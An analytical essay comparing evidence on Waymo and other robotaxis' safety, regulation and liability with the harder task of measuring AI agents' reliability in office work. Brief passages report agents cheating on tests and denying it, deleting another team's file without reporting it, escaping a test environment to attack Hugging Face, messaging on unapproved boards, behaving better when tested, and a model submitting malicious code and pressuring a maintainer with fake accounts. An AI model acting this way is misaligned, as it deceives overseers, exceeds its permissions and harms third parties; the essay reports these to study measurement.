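*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, of insurance claims from Waymo's first 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers. In a tougher comparison, with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains little of the difference. Claims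 also depend partly on who is to blame, whereas Waymo's own crash counts include crashes regardless of fault.

Professional drivers are another natural benchmark for a taxi. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise crashed considerably more often. The result for Waymo was tentative because the comparison included only about a million of its driverless miles. Cruise had only about three-quarters of a million, but its result shows that a crash comparison can identify a poor driver early, because a driver that crashes often has enough crashes to measure after relatively few miles.

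Waymo's authorship matters because the company chose which outcomes to compare and built the benchmark. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, including a study of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the benchmark. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Swiss Re's study isn't fully independent either, because Swiss Re worked with Waymo.

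IIHS provides a more independent check. Its researchers looked at 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024, and judged that an ordinary person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Those 64 crashes were 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

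The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable, but not enough to reverse it. Jang used a language model to apply a similar standard and classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the 21.6% that IIHS kept. If Waymo's total rose in proportion, from 64 to 79, the reduction would still be about 60%.

The city figures vary more. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo's own comparison found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS counted many crashes without injuries and used a different benchmark, so both figures can be right, but the estimated size of Waymo's advantage there depends heavily on the method.

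Independent researchers still depend on what companies write. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the damage records.

### When the software changes

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues that miles driven in the past may be poor evidence about today's cars because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Waymo pools the data from all versions because splitting it would leave too few crashes to compare.

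Waymo's rapid growth makes this less serious than it sounds. The fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it drove more than a third of its miles in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the earlier results in Waymo (2026), which run through March, leaves only April through June. In those three months, the cars had about 28 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 162. The figures are approximate because of rounding, but the reduction was still a little over 80%.

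A bad update could reach every car at once, and the company would notice a rise in injury crashes much sooner than a rise in serious ones. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars have about 11 injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, a test with a false alarm rate below 5% would have about an 86% chance of detecting the change within four weeks. Serious crashes happen only two or three times a year at that mileage, so the same test would need nearly five years of data to detect a doubling.

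Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a collision, such as driving into closed construction zones. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes another example. Waymo recalled its software because cars had passed stopped school buses, and said it had finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA reported that most of the known incidents had happened after that date. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents would not appear in its crash record.

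### Why agents are harder to measure

The number of failures a company observes depends on exposure, the amount of activity over which it counts them. General agents accumulate exposure much faster than cars. To show with 95% confidence that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, a company needs three million tasks without such harm. A service that handles a million tasks a day would reach that number in three days. But the assumptions behind the formula hold much less well for agents than for cars.

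Open-ended work has no standard unit of exposure like the mile. One task might be to answer an email and another to rebuild a database. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks in 100,000 steps and deletes one important file. It has failed once per 1,000 tasks, or once per 100,000 steps. Longer tasks would raise the failure rate per task even if the rate per step stayed the same. Even when exposure is measured in miles, analysts can confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compared its own rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would look much worse than it was.

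A crash usually leaves damage and another driver who may complain, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months. Agents' everyday failures also have no public record comparable to the federal crash file. Companies may be slow to disclose even serious incidents. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI reportedly knew about this for many months before disclosing it.

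Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable substitute for a report. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

There is also no human baseline, because nobody keeps statewide records of office workers' mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file. Even a good baseline would soon be out of date, because people keep finding new uses for agents. Waymo can reweight its benchmark when its cars move into a new district, but an agent that summarised documents in spring may be making payments by autumn, and its record on summaries is poor evidence of how reliably it makes payments.

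The most problematic assumption is that failures are independent. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so one unusual condition can make all of them fail together. If a condition that causes every copy to do harm arises once a year on average, a three-day test would miss it more than 99% of the time, even if the test covered a billion tasks. Robotaxis also share software, but most of the hazards they meet affect only one or two cars at a time.

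Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Because the agents were communicating, counting them as 1,200 independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

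### Scenario tests, monitoring and safety cases

Since nobody can yet calculate a crash rate for agents, developers and testers use other kinds of evidence. One is the benchmark, a set of prepared situations like a driving test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 with 17 such benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

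Its cheating benchmark puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

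Differences that large are evidence of which models cheat more, but much weaker evidence of how often a model would cheat at work, because the testers chose situations that make cheating possible. They also used only 25 scenarios. If those were a random sample of real tasks, a model that never cheated in them could still cheat on up to 11% of real tasks, and repeating the same scenarios wouldn't lower that limit much. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

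Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that some people expect cheating on minor tasks to predict worse behaviour elsewhere. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. That is a reason to take the scores seriously, but they still don't measure the rate of serious harm.

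A model may also behave better if it suspects a test. Suppose a model cheats in 8% of real tasks, but recognises nine in ten tests and never cheats in those. Its measured cheating rate would then be 0.8%. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 0.8% without moving the estimate closer to 8%.

Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios, but it works only if the monitor detects failures. If it catches a share *d* of them, showing that the failure rate is below *r* takes about 3/(*dr*) tasks without an alarm. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3.75 million tasks with a monitor that catches 80% of failures, and 30 million with one that catches 10%. The company can estimate *d* by planting known failures, though failures that an agent conceals may be harder to catch than planted ones.

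A safety case is a written argument, based on several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Waymo prepares one by listing hazards, setting a standard for each and testing every new version against those standards. Developers of agents can build one from scenario tests, monitoring and limits on what an agent may access. For example, they can argue that an agent will not destroy records because it has no permission to delete them. Waymo can also check its argument against crashes over hundreds of millions of miles. Developers of agents have no comparable record, so a mistake in their argument may go undiscovered until an agent does serious damage.

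## California's freeway ban: regulation and liability as causes of narrow operation

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, despite their low injury rates, after several drove into closed lanes. The cars hit nothing in those lanes. The order removed freeways from their operational design domain. If driverless cars stay within limits mainly because of officials and courts, their narrow operation is poor evidence that AI works best when it is narrow.

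### Two freeway pauses in 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in Phoenix one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding some other hazard.

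A safety committee at Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents and again on 19 May, when the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles by updating the software in cars it already owned. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed cars when they detected a possible zone. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, while Sataua dates the gradual return of rides to late July. Both dates could be right if the cars first returned to freeways without passengers.

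The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit and called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

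Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts it at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The recall documents list eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the other recall, which followed a collision. The car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

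The 13 freeway incidents that Waymo described from the spring were clustered on three days, because every car runs much the same software and a row of cones that misleads one can mislead the next. The counts also show no clear benefit from the June update, with 13 incidents over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. Working out whether the incident rate fell would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

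The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it allows them back on freeways, and it has not set a date. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. The state could ban them from freeways without closing the service because Waymo's permission already came with stated conditions.

### How permission depends on the domain

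California's DMV issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them, which means opening them to the public. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permission to test with a driver and six with permission to test without one, and described Waymo as the only one with a deployment permit. To charge passengers, a company also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. In August 2026 the commission let Waymo expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

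A company applying for a deployment permit must state the roads and conditions it designed its cars for and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside those limits. The DMV therefore approves limits that the company has proposed, though it can tighten them later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* summarises rules that also let officials declare a temporary no-entry zone during an emergency. Driverless cars already inside must leave, and the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars break the rule.

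The federal government regulates the vehicle itself. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. They include no test of how well software drives and no limits on where a driverless car may go. If a car proves dangerous on the road, NHTSA can press for a recall.

Tesla itself certified that its Cybercab meets federal safety standards, although the car lacks the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors those standards generally require. A company would usually seek an exemption for such a car, according to Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (2026), but exemptions cover only a small number of vehicles a year and Tesla had announced none. NHTSA opened a query on 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab service began. According to NHTSA's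 *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine Tesla's technical data and how far the company relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car. An adverse finding could take the Cybercab off the road because of its missing controls, regardless of how well the software drives.

European countries require approval before a vehicle enters service. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer describes the domain and the authorities assess the vehicle for use within it. The rules initially allowed at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Some United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, set the domain themselves, so they limit a system's operation regardless of what its software can do. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, at first covered only speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour,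 on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. Later amendments raised the speed limit to 130.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more flexible. It lets ministers authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" in specified locations and circumstances. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of an average driver. In principle, the specified locations could include every road in the country if the company showed that its car was good enough for all of them.

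### Who pays after a crash

After an ordinary crash, the driver at fault pays, usually through an insurer. A robotaxi has no driver, so an injured person will normally claim against the company that runs it, the manufacturer or both. Waymo owns its cars and develops their software, so it has few others to share the cost with. Britain passed a law in 2018 to spare victims from having to argue about software. The insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the fault.

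Compensation can be a small part of what a crash costs the company. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software did not recognise that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said that the company had not shown it footage of the dragging.

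Cruise then stopped its driverless cars in every other state. It reportedly settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, and it paid federal and state authorities about $2 million in penalties. These sums were small compared with what General Motors was spending on Cruise. GM cited cost and competition when it gave up on the robotaxis about 14 months later, so the lost permits were not the only cause. But with no driverless service and little public trust, Cruise was in a poor position to ask for more money.

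A jury can make a company pay much more than Cruise did in its settlement. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and struck a parked vehicle. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

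The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and then let people use it on other roads. In effect, they faulted Tesla for not geofencing it. A manufacturer that takes this argument seriously has a reason to keep its software from running anywhere it has not shown the software to work, even if no regulator requires it.

The strength of that reason depends on the software. Suppose a company earns *m* dollars a mile on a new kind of road before paying for accidents, its cars cause *h* serious accidents per mile there, and each costs it *L* dollars. Opening the road is profitable only if

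m > hL.

At 50 cents a mile and $10 million an accident, the company can afford one serious accident every 20 million miles. If each accident cost $243 million, like the Florida verdict, it could afford only one every 486 million miles. Waymo's whole fleet would take more than two years to drive that far at its early 2026 pace. A car that almost never caused serious accidents would be worth sending anywhere, however much juries awarded. Fear of liability therefore keeps the company's cars mostly out of places where it doubts its own software.

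### Do the limits disappear where permits are light?

If permits alone kept robotaxis inside geofences, companies would drop the geofences in states with few requirements. The three states below have quite different requirements, and Waymo offered freeway rides in all of them before the November pause.

| State | What a company needs before selling driverless rides | Where Waymo offered freeway rides |
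|---|---|---|
| California | A DMV permit tied to a stated domain, and the utilities commission's approval to carry passengers | Bay Area and Los Angeles County |
| Arizona | Mainly a written statement that the car meets legal requirements, a plan for dealing with police, and a ride-hailing permit | Phoenix |
| Texas | Little beyond registration, insurance and basic equipment until May 2026; since then, state authorisation that rests largely on the company's own statements | Austin, but not Dallas, Houston or San Antonio |

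Companies still used geofences. Waymo started in one Phoenix suburb, although Arizona would have let it operate more widely, and its first zones in Texas were small. Tesla also limited where its cars could drive. Even the Cybercab, which went into service without prior federal approval, began in limited parts of Austin.

Waymo may be cautious in Texas partly to keep the trust of officials in California, which would fit the nationwide freeway pause. But Waymo has also narrowed its domain when no regulator had told it to, after finding something its software could not do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that came to a flooded section of a 40-mile-an-hour road on 20 April 2026. The car detected the water and slowed down but did not stop. That same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of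 flooding. It did not decide on a recall until four days later, and the filing mentions no outside order.

Waymo also has permission to drive in more of California than it serves. On 21 November 2025, the DMV extended the company's permitted area well beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that Waymo had announced no timetable for using the new areas. The delay wasn't entirely its choice, because it still lacked the utilities commission's approval to carry paying passengers there.

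San Diego and Tampa offer a cleaner comparison. San Diego needed approvals from two state bodies, and the second came about two weeks before the first riders. Florida requires no comparable operating permit, yet Waymo opened both cities on the same dates. Waymo may have wanted to launch the two together, but California's permits evidently did not put San Diego far behind Tampa.

Law has a clearer effect on trucks. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* describes a de facto ban on driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds, which labour groups had helped to sustain. Meanwhile, the driverless-truck company Aurora was running its trucks in Texas. Aurora had much the same trucks in both states, so the difference between the states was largely legal. California has since approved testing of heavy trucks, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*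 (2026).

The November ban is another case in which the law mattered, because Waymo was slower to act than in the spring. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a construction zone. In November its cars were still driving into closed lanes four days after the Burlingame incident, and the DMV issued the ban two days after that. Without the ban, Waymo might have kept driving on freeways while it worked on another update.

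Cost also explains some of the boundaries. By BCG's estimate of the cost of opening a city, many small towns would not be worth serving even if the software drove perfectly there. But cost gives Waymo less reason to leave out freeways that run through a city it already serves, because a faster route would let each car complete more rides. Most of its cities had no freeway rides even before November, and the incidents may be why. Reliability therefore seems to explain most of the limits inside a city. Cost helps determine which cities come first, and the law can delay a launch or shrink a domain.

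### Office agents face fewer limits

An employer usually needs no permit to have an agent answer customers, edit a database or pay invoices. Software that makes medical diagnoses is one exception, but no authority licenses general office agents task by task. An official who thought agents were handling payments badly therefore couldn't restrict them by removing payments from a permit. Developers publish test results and forbid some uses, but they don't normally list the tasks they have shown their agents can do reliably, so agents have no equivalent of Waymo's stated domain.

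Contracts also protect the seller. Standard terms for business software often exclude indirect losses and cap the seller's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If a company pays $100,000 a year for an agent that destroys records worth $5 million, it may recover only 2% of its loss. Waymo can ask its passengers to accept terms too, but pedestrians and other drivers haven't agreed to any.

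Outsiders can still sue when an agent harms them, though the obvious defendant is the business that used the agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The seller of an agent has much less reason to avoid risky tasks than a robotaxi company has to avoid doubtful roads, because the seller's contract can limit what it pays when something goes wrong. Suppose the seller earns 20 cents a task, and one task in 100,000 goes wrong at a cost of $50,000. The expected loss is 50 cents a task, so a seller that had to pay all of it would keep the agent away from that work. If the contract makes the seller pay only a tenth, its expected cost is 5 cents a task and its expected profit is 15 cents.

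The customer bears the other 45 cents, and so has a reason to limit the agent. A firm that knew the error rate could forbid the agent to make payments, or have an employee approve each one. The agent's operation would still be narrow, but the limits would be in the customer's access settings instead of the product. But customers often don't know the error rate, because agents' failures are hard to count, and a firm that underestimates it will allow the agent to do too much.

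The role of regulation and liability weakens the argument that other useful AI will probably reach the public first as narrow systems because driverless cars did. Robotaxi companies pay heavily for failures outside their domain and can lose their permission to operate. Sellers of office agents face much less of either pressure, so they can profitably offer a general product that is less reliable than a robotaxi has to be. Their willingness to sell it is therefore weak evidence that it is safe for every task a customer might give it.

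Forecasts of when other work will be automated, if based on how long driving took, need correcting for any delay caused by permits and lawsuits. Judging by comparisons between states, the correction for permits is small. A larger correction is needed for the reliability a self-driving service must reach before anyone can sell it. The size of that second correction for a particular office job depends on whether somebody can catch and undo the AI agent's mistakes.

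## Software agents in office work: how tolerance for errors changes the comparison

A task tolerates errors to the extent that people can notice and undo them before they do harm. An accountant who types a wrong figure can usually correct it before anyone relies on it, but a driver who misjudges a gap in traffic can't take the manoeuvre back. If most office work tolerates errors, agents could be useful there at a level of reliability too low for a robotaxi, and the long wait for driverless cars would be weak evidence about office work.

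### Vigilance and checking

When Christiano conceded his bets on self-driving cars in July 2023, he argued that some people were reading too much into one example by concluding that reliability would delay AI everywhere. Even among human jobs, driving is known for depending on vigilance. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the driver mainly has to avoid a mistake in a rare dangerous one. Software engineers write tests and think their code over, and they seldom have to make a long run of snap judgements that they can't check. He added that when an exceptional moment does matter in such a job, it is more often an opportunity than a potential disaster.

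When failures do little harm and success is easy to check, a software agent can try repeatedly. If a program finds a faster algorithm in only one attempt in ten, and a quick test shows whether each attempt worked, thirty independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. The failures use only computing time. Repetition does not help a self-driving taxi in the same way, because each passenger needs their own trip to go well.

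Karpathy thinks some software is much closer to driving in how little error it tolerates. He told Patel that a failure does little harm in casual programming, but that a mistake in production code, which customers depend on, can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. A car can injure or kill, but in software, he said, "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be".

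Patel added that human drivers make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. A coding agent that met the same standard would get through seven years' worth of work in far less than seven years. If agents did the daily work of 100,000 engineers and made one catastrophic mistake per seven years of work, or about 1,750 working days, they would cause about 57 catastrophes a day. But 100,000 human engineers with the same error rate would cause just as many, so the volume of work is not in itself a reason to hold agents to a higher standard than the people they replace.

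Karpathy's example is more persuasive as a point about how hard mistakes are to detect. A test checks that code does what its author intended, but a security hole is usually something the author never thought of, so code can pass every test and still contain one. Christiano was describing most jobs and Karpathy a particular kind of software, so both can be right. Which view fits a given job depends on what share of the mistakes a check can catch in time.

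### What a check is worth

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or 37%. Now add a check after every step that catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of steps still go wrong, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or 90%. In general, for an error rate *e*, a check that catches a share *c* of errors, and *n* steps, the chance of success is

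(1 − e(1 − c))^n.

| Share of errors that the check repairs | Errors left per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.01% | 99% |

Catching nine errors in ten has the same effect as one step in the march of nines, without any improvement to the model. The repairs also take little work in this example, because 100 steps produce only one error on average. A car can check its own plans too, as Waymo's does, but it has only a fraction of a second to do so and can use only the information its sensors have already collected.

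If the first check leaves success at 90%, a second could raise it to 99% by catching nine in ten of the remaining errors. That requires the two checks to have different weaknesses. An automated reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may misinterpret an instruction in the same way. A second reviewer that caught only half of the remaining errors would raise success to 95%. One that missed exactly the same errors as the first would leave it at 90%, and running more copies of it would not help.

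Other work has no easy test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which the experimenters asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions. They gave those questions to leading agents, along with thousands of dollars in credits for using AI models, and concluded that agents can't yet do this kind of research. Agents had already made progress on research tasks whose results are easy to verify. In open-ended research, it is often unclear whether an attempt has succeeded, and the researcher has to choose which hypotheses to test and when to turn back. Two papers are a small sample and models are improving quickly, but a better model's results aren't necessarily easier to check, and an agent saves no time if checking its result takes a person as long as producing it would have.

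### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for the whole rise.

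Success varied even more with the kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the work of watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the work of writing the code that runs finished models for users. Agents did better on the task that sounds more like driving, since watching a training run requires vigilance. But 79% is still short of the first nine (90%), and a training run rarely needs a response within a second.

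Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate. That is probably too harsh, because the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

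For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each task and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving these out probably favours work that is easy to check, so the success rate across all the tasks researchers delegate could be lower.

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use these agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, according to EconoTimes. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical and the researchers work for the company that makes the agents, but the answers are still striking given how often the agents fail.

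An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and she does the work herself whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, she spends an average of just under two hours per task (20 minutes plus 54% of three hours). Even a 25% success rate saves her an average of 25 minutes per task. If computing time is cheap, the agent is worth trying whenever its chance of success exceeds the checking time divided by the task time, which is 11% in this example.

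The calculation assumes that she recognises every failure. If she misses one failure in ten, she will accept a wrong result on 5.4% of all the tasks, and about one in ten of the results she accepts will be wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the results next.

### How length trades against reliability

METR, a research organisation, measures an AI model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. The best-known version uses a 50% success rate, but an 80% version is closer to what an employer would want. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at three hours and six minutes in May 2026, the length the median forecaster had expected for the end of the year. Newer models have come out since.

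A simple model gives a rough idea of the horizon at other success rates. If the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, an 80% horizon of 186 minutes implies a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours, a 99% horizon of about eight minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about 50 seconds. METR estimates 50% horizons from its own test results, which may give a different number. Real agents also don't fail at a constant rate, since some short tasks are hard for them and some long ones are easy. Even so, the calculation shows that an employer who needs 99.9% reliability without checks can hand over only much shorter tasks than one who can accept one failure in five.

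### From more code to more software

The success rates describe single tasks. Two studies in 2026 measured what happened to output when programmers used AI for months.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

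The company reached its target in the tenth month, when developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Typical pull requests also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Part of the rise was a company-wide trend that may have had causes other than AI. After allowing for that trend, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

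The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

In the 100-step example, suppose that human review was the only check and that reviewers caught nine in ten errors in the tasks they checked. If they reviewed 89% of the tasks, 85% of all tasks would succeed. If they reviewed 68%, 73% would succeed.

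He and colleagues found no such decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught errors that people used to catch, or some errors may not have been discovered yet. He and colleagues point out that counting reversals misses outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

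Data from other companies looks much worse. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites March 2026 figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and tracked 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request more than tripled and the median review took over five times as long. The company that He and colleagues studied was unusually favourable for introducing AI, and developers there could use it without limit. Their design is also better at isolating AI's effect on output, because it compares developers with themselves. But their measures of quality are too coarse to rule out the problems that Faros reports.

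Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined how much of the extra code became software that people could use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work alone.

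| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The figures come mostly from public projects, so they leave out software that businesses write for themselves.

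Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with one stage, where AI output *A* and human effort *H* start at 1 and have equal weight, the final output is

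Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3).

Doubling *A* raises *Y* by 21%, but even unlimited *A* raises it by only 26%, because people still have the same amount of time to deal with what the AI produces.

Checking therefore takes human effort that the 100-step example left out. A company can use an unreliable agent because people catch its mistakes, but the need for their review limits how much the agent adds. Its contribution also depends on somebody deciding what is worth building and on customers wanting it.

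### Harm that nobody can simply undo

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted.

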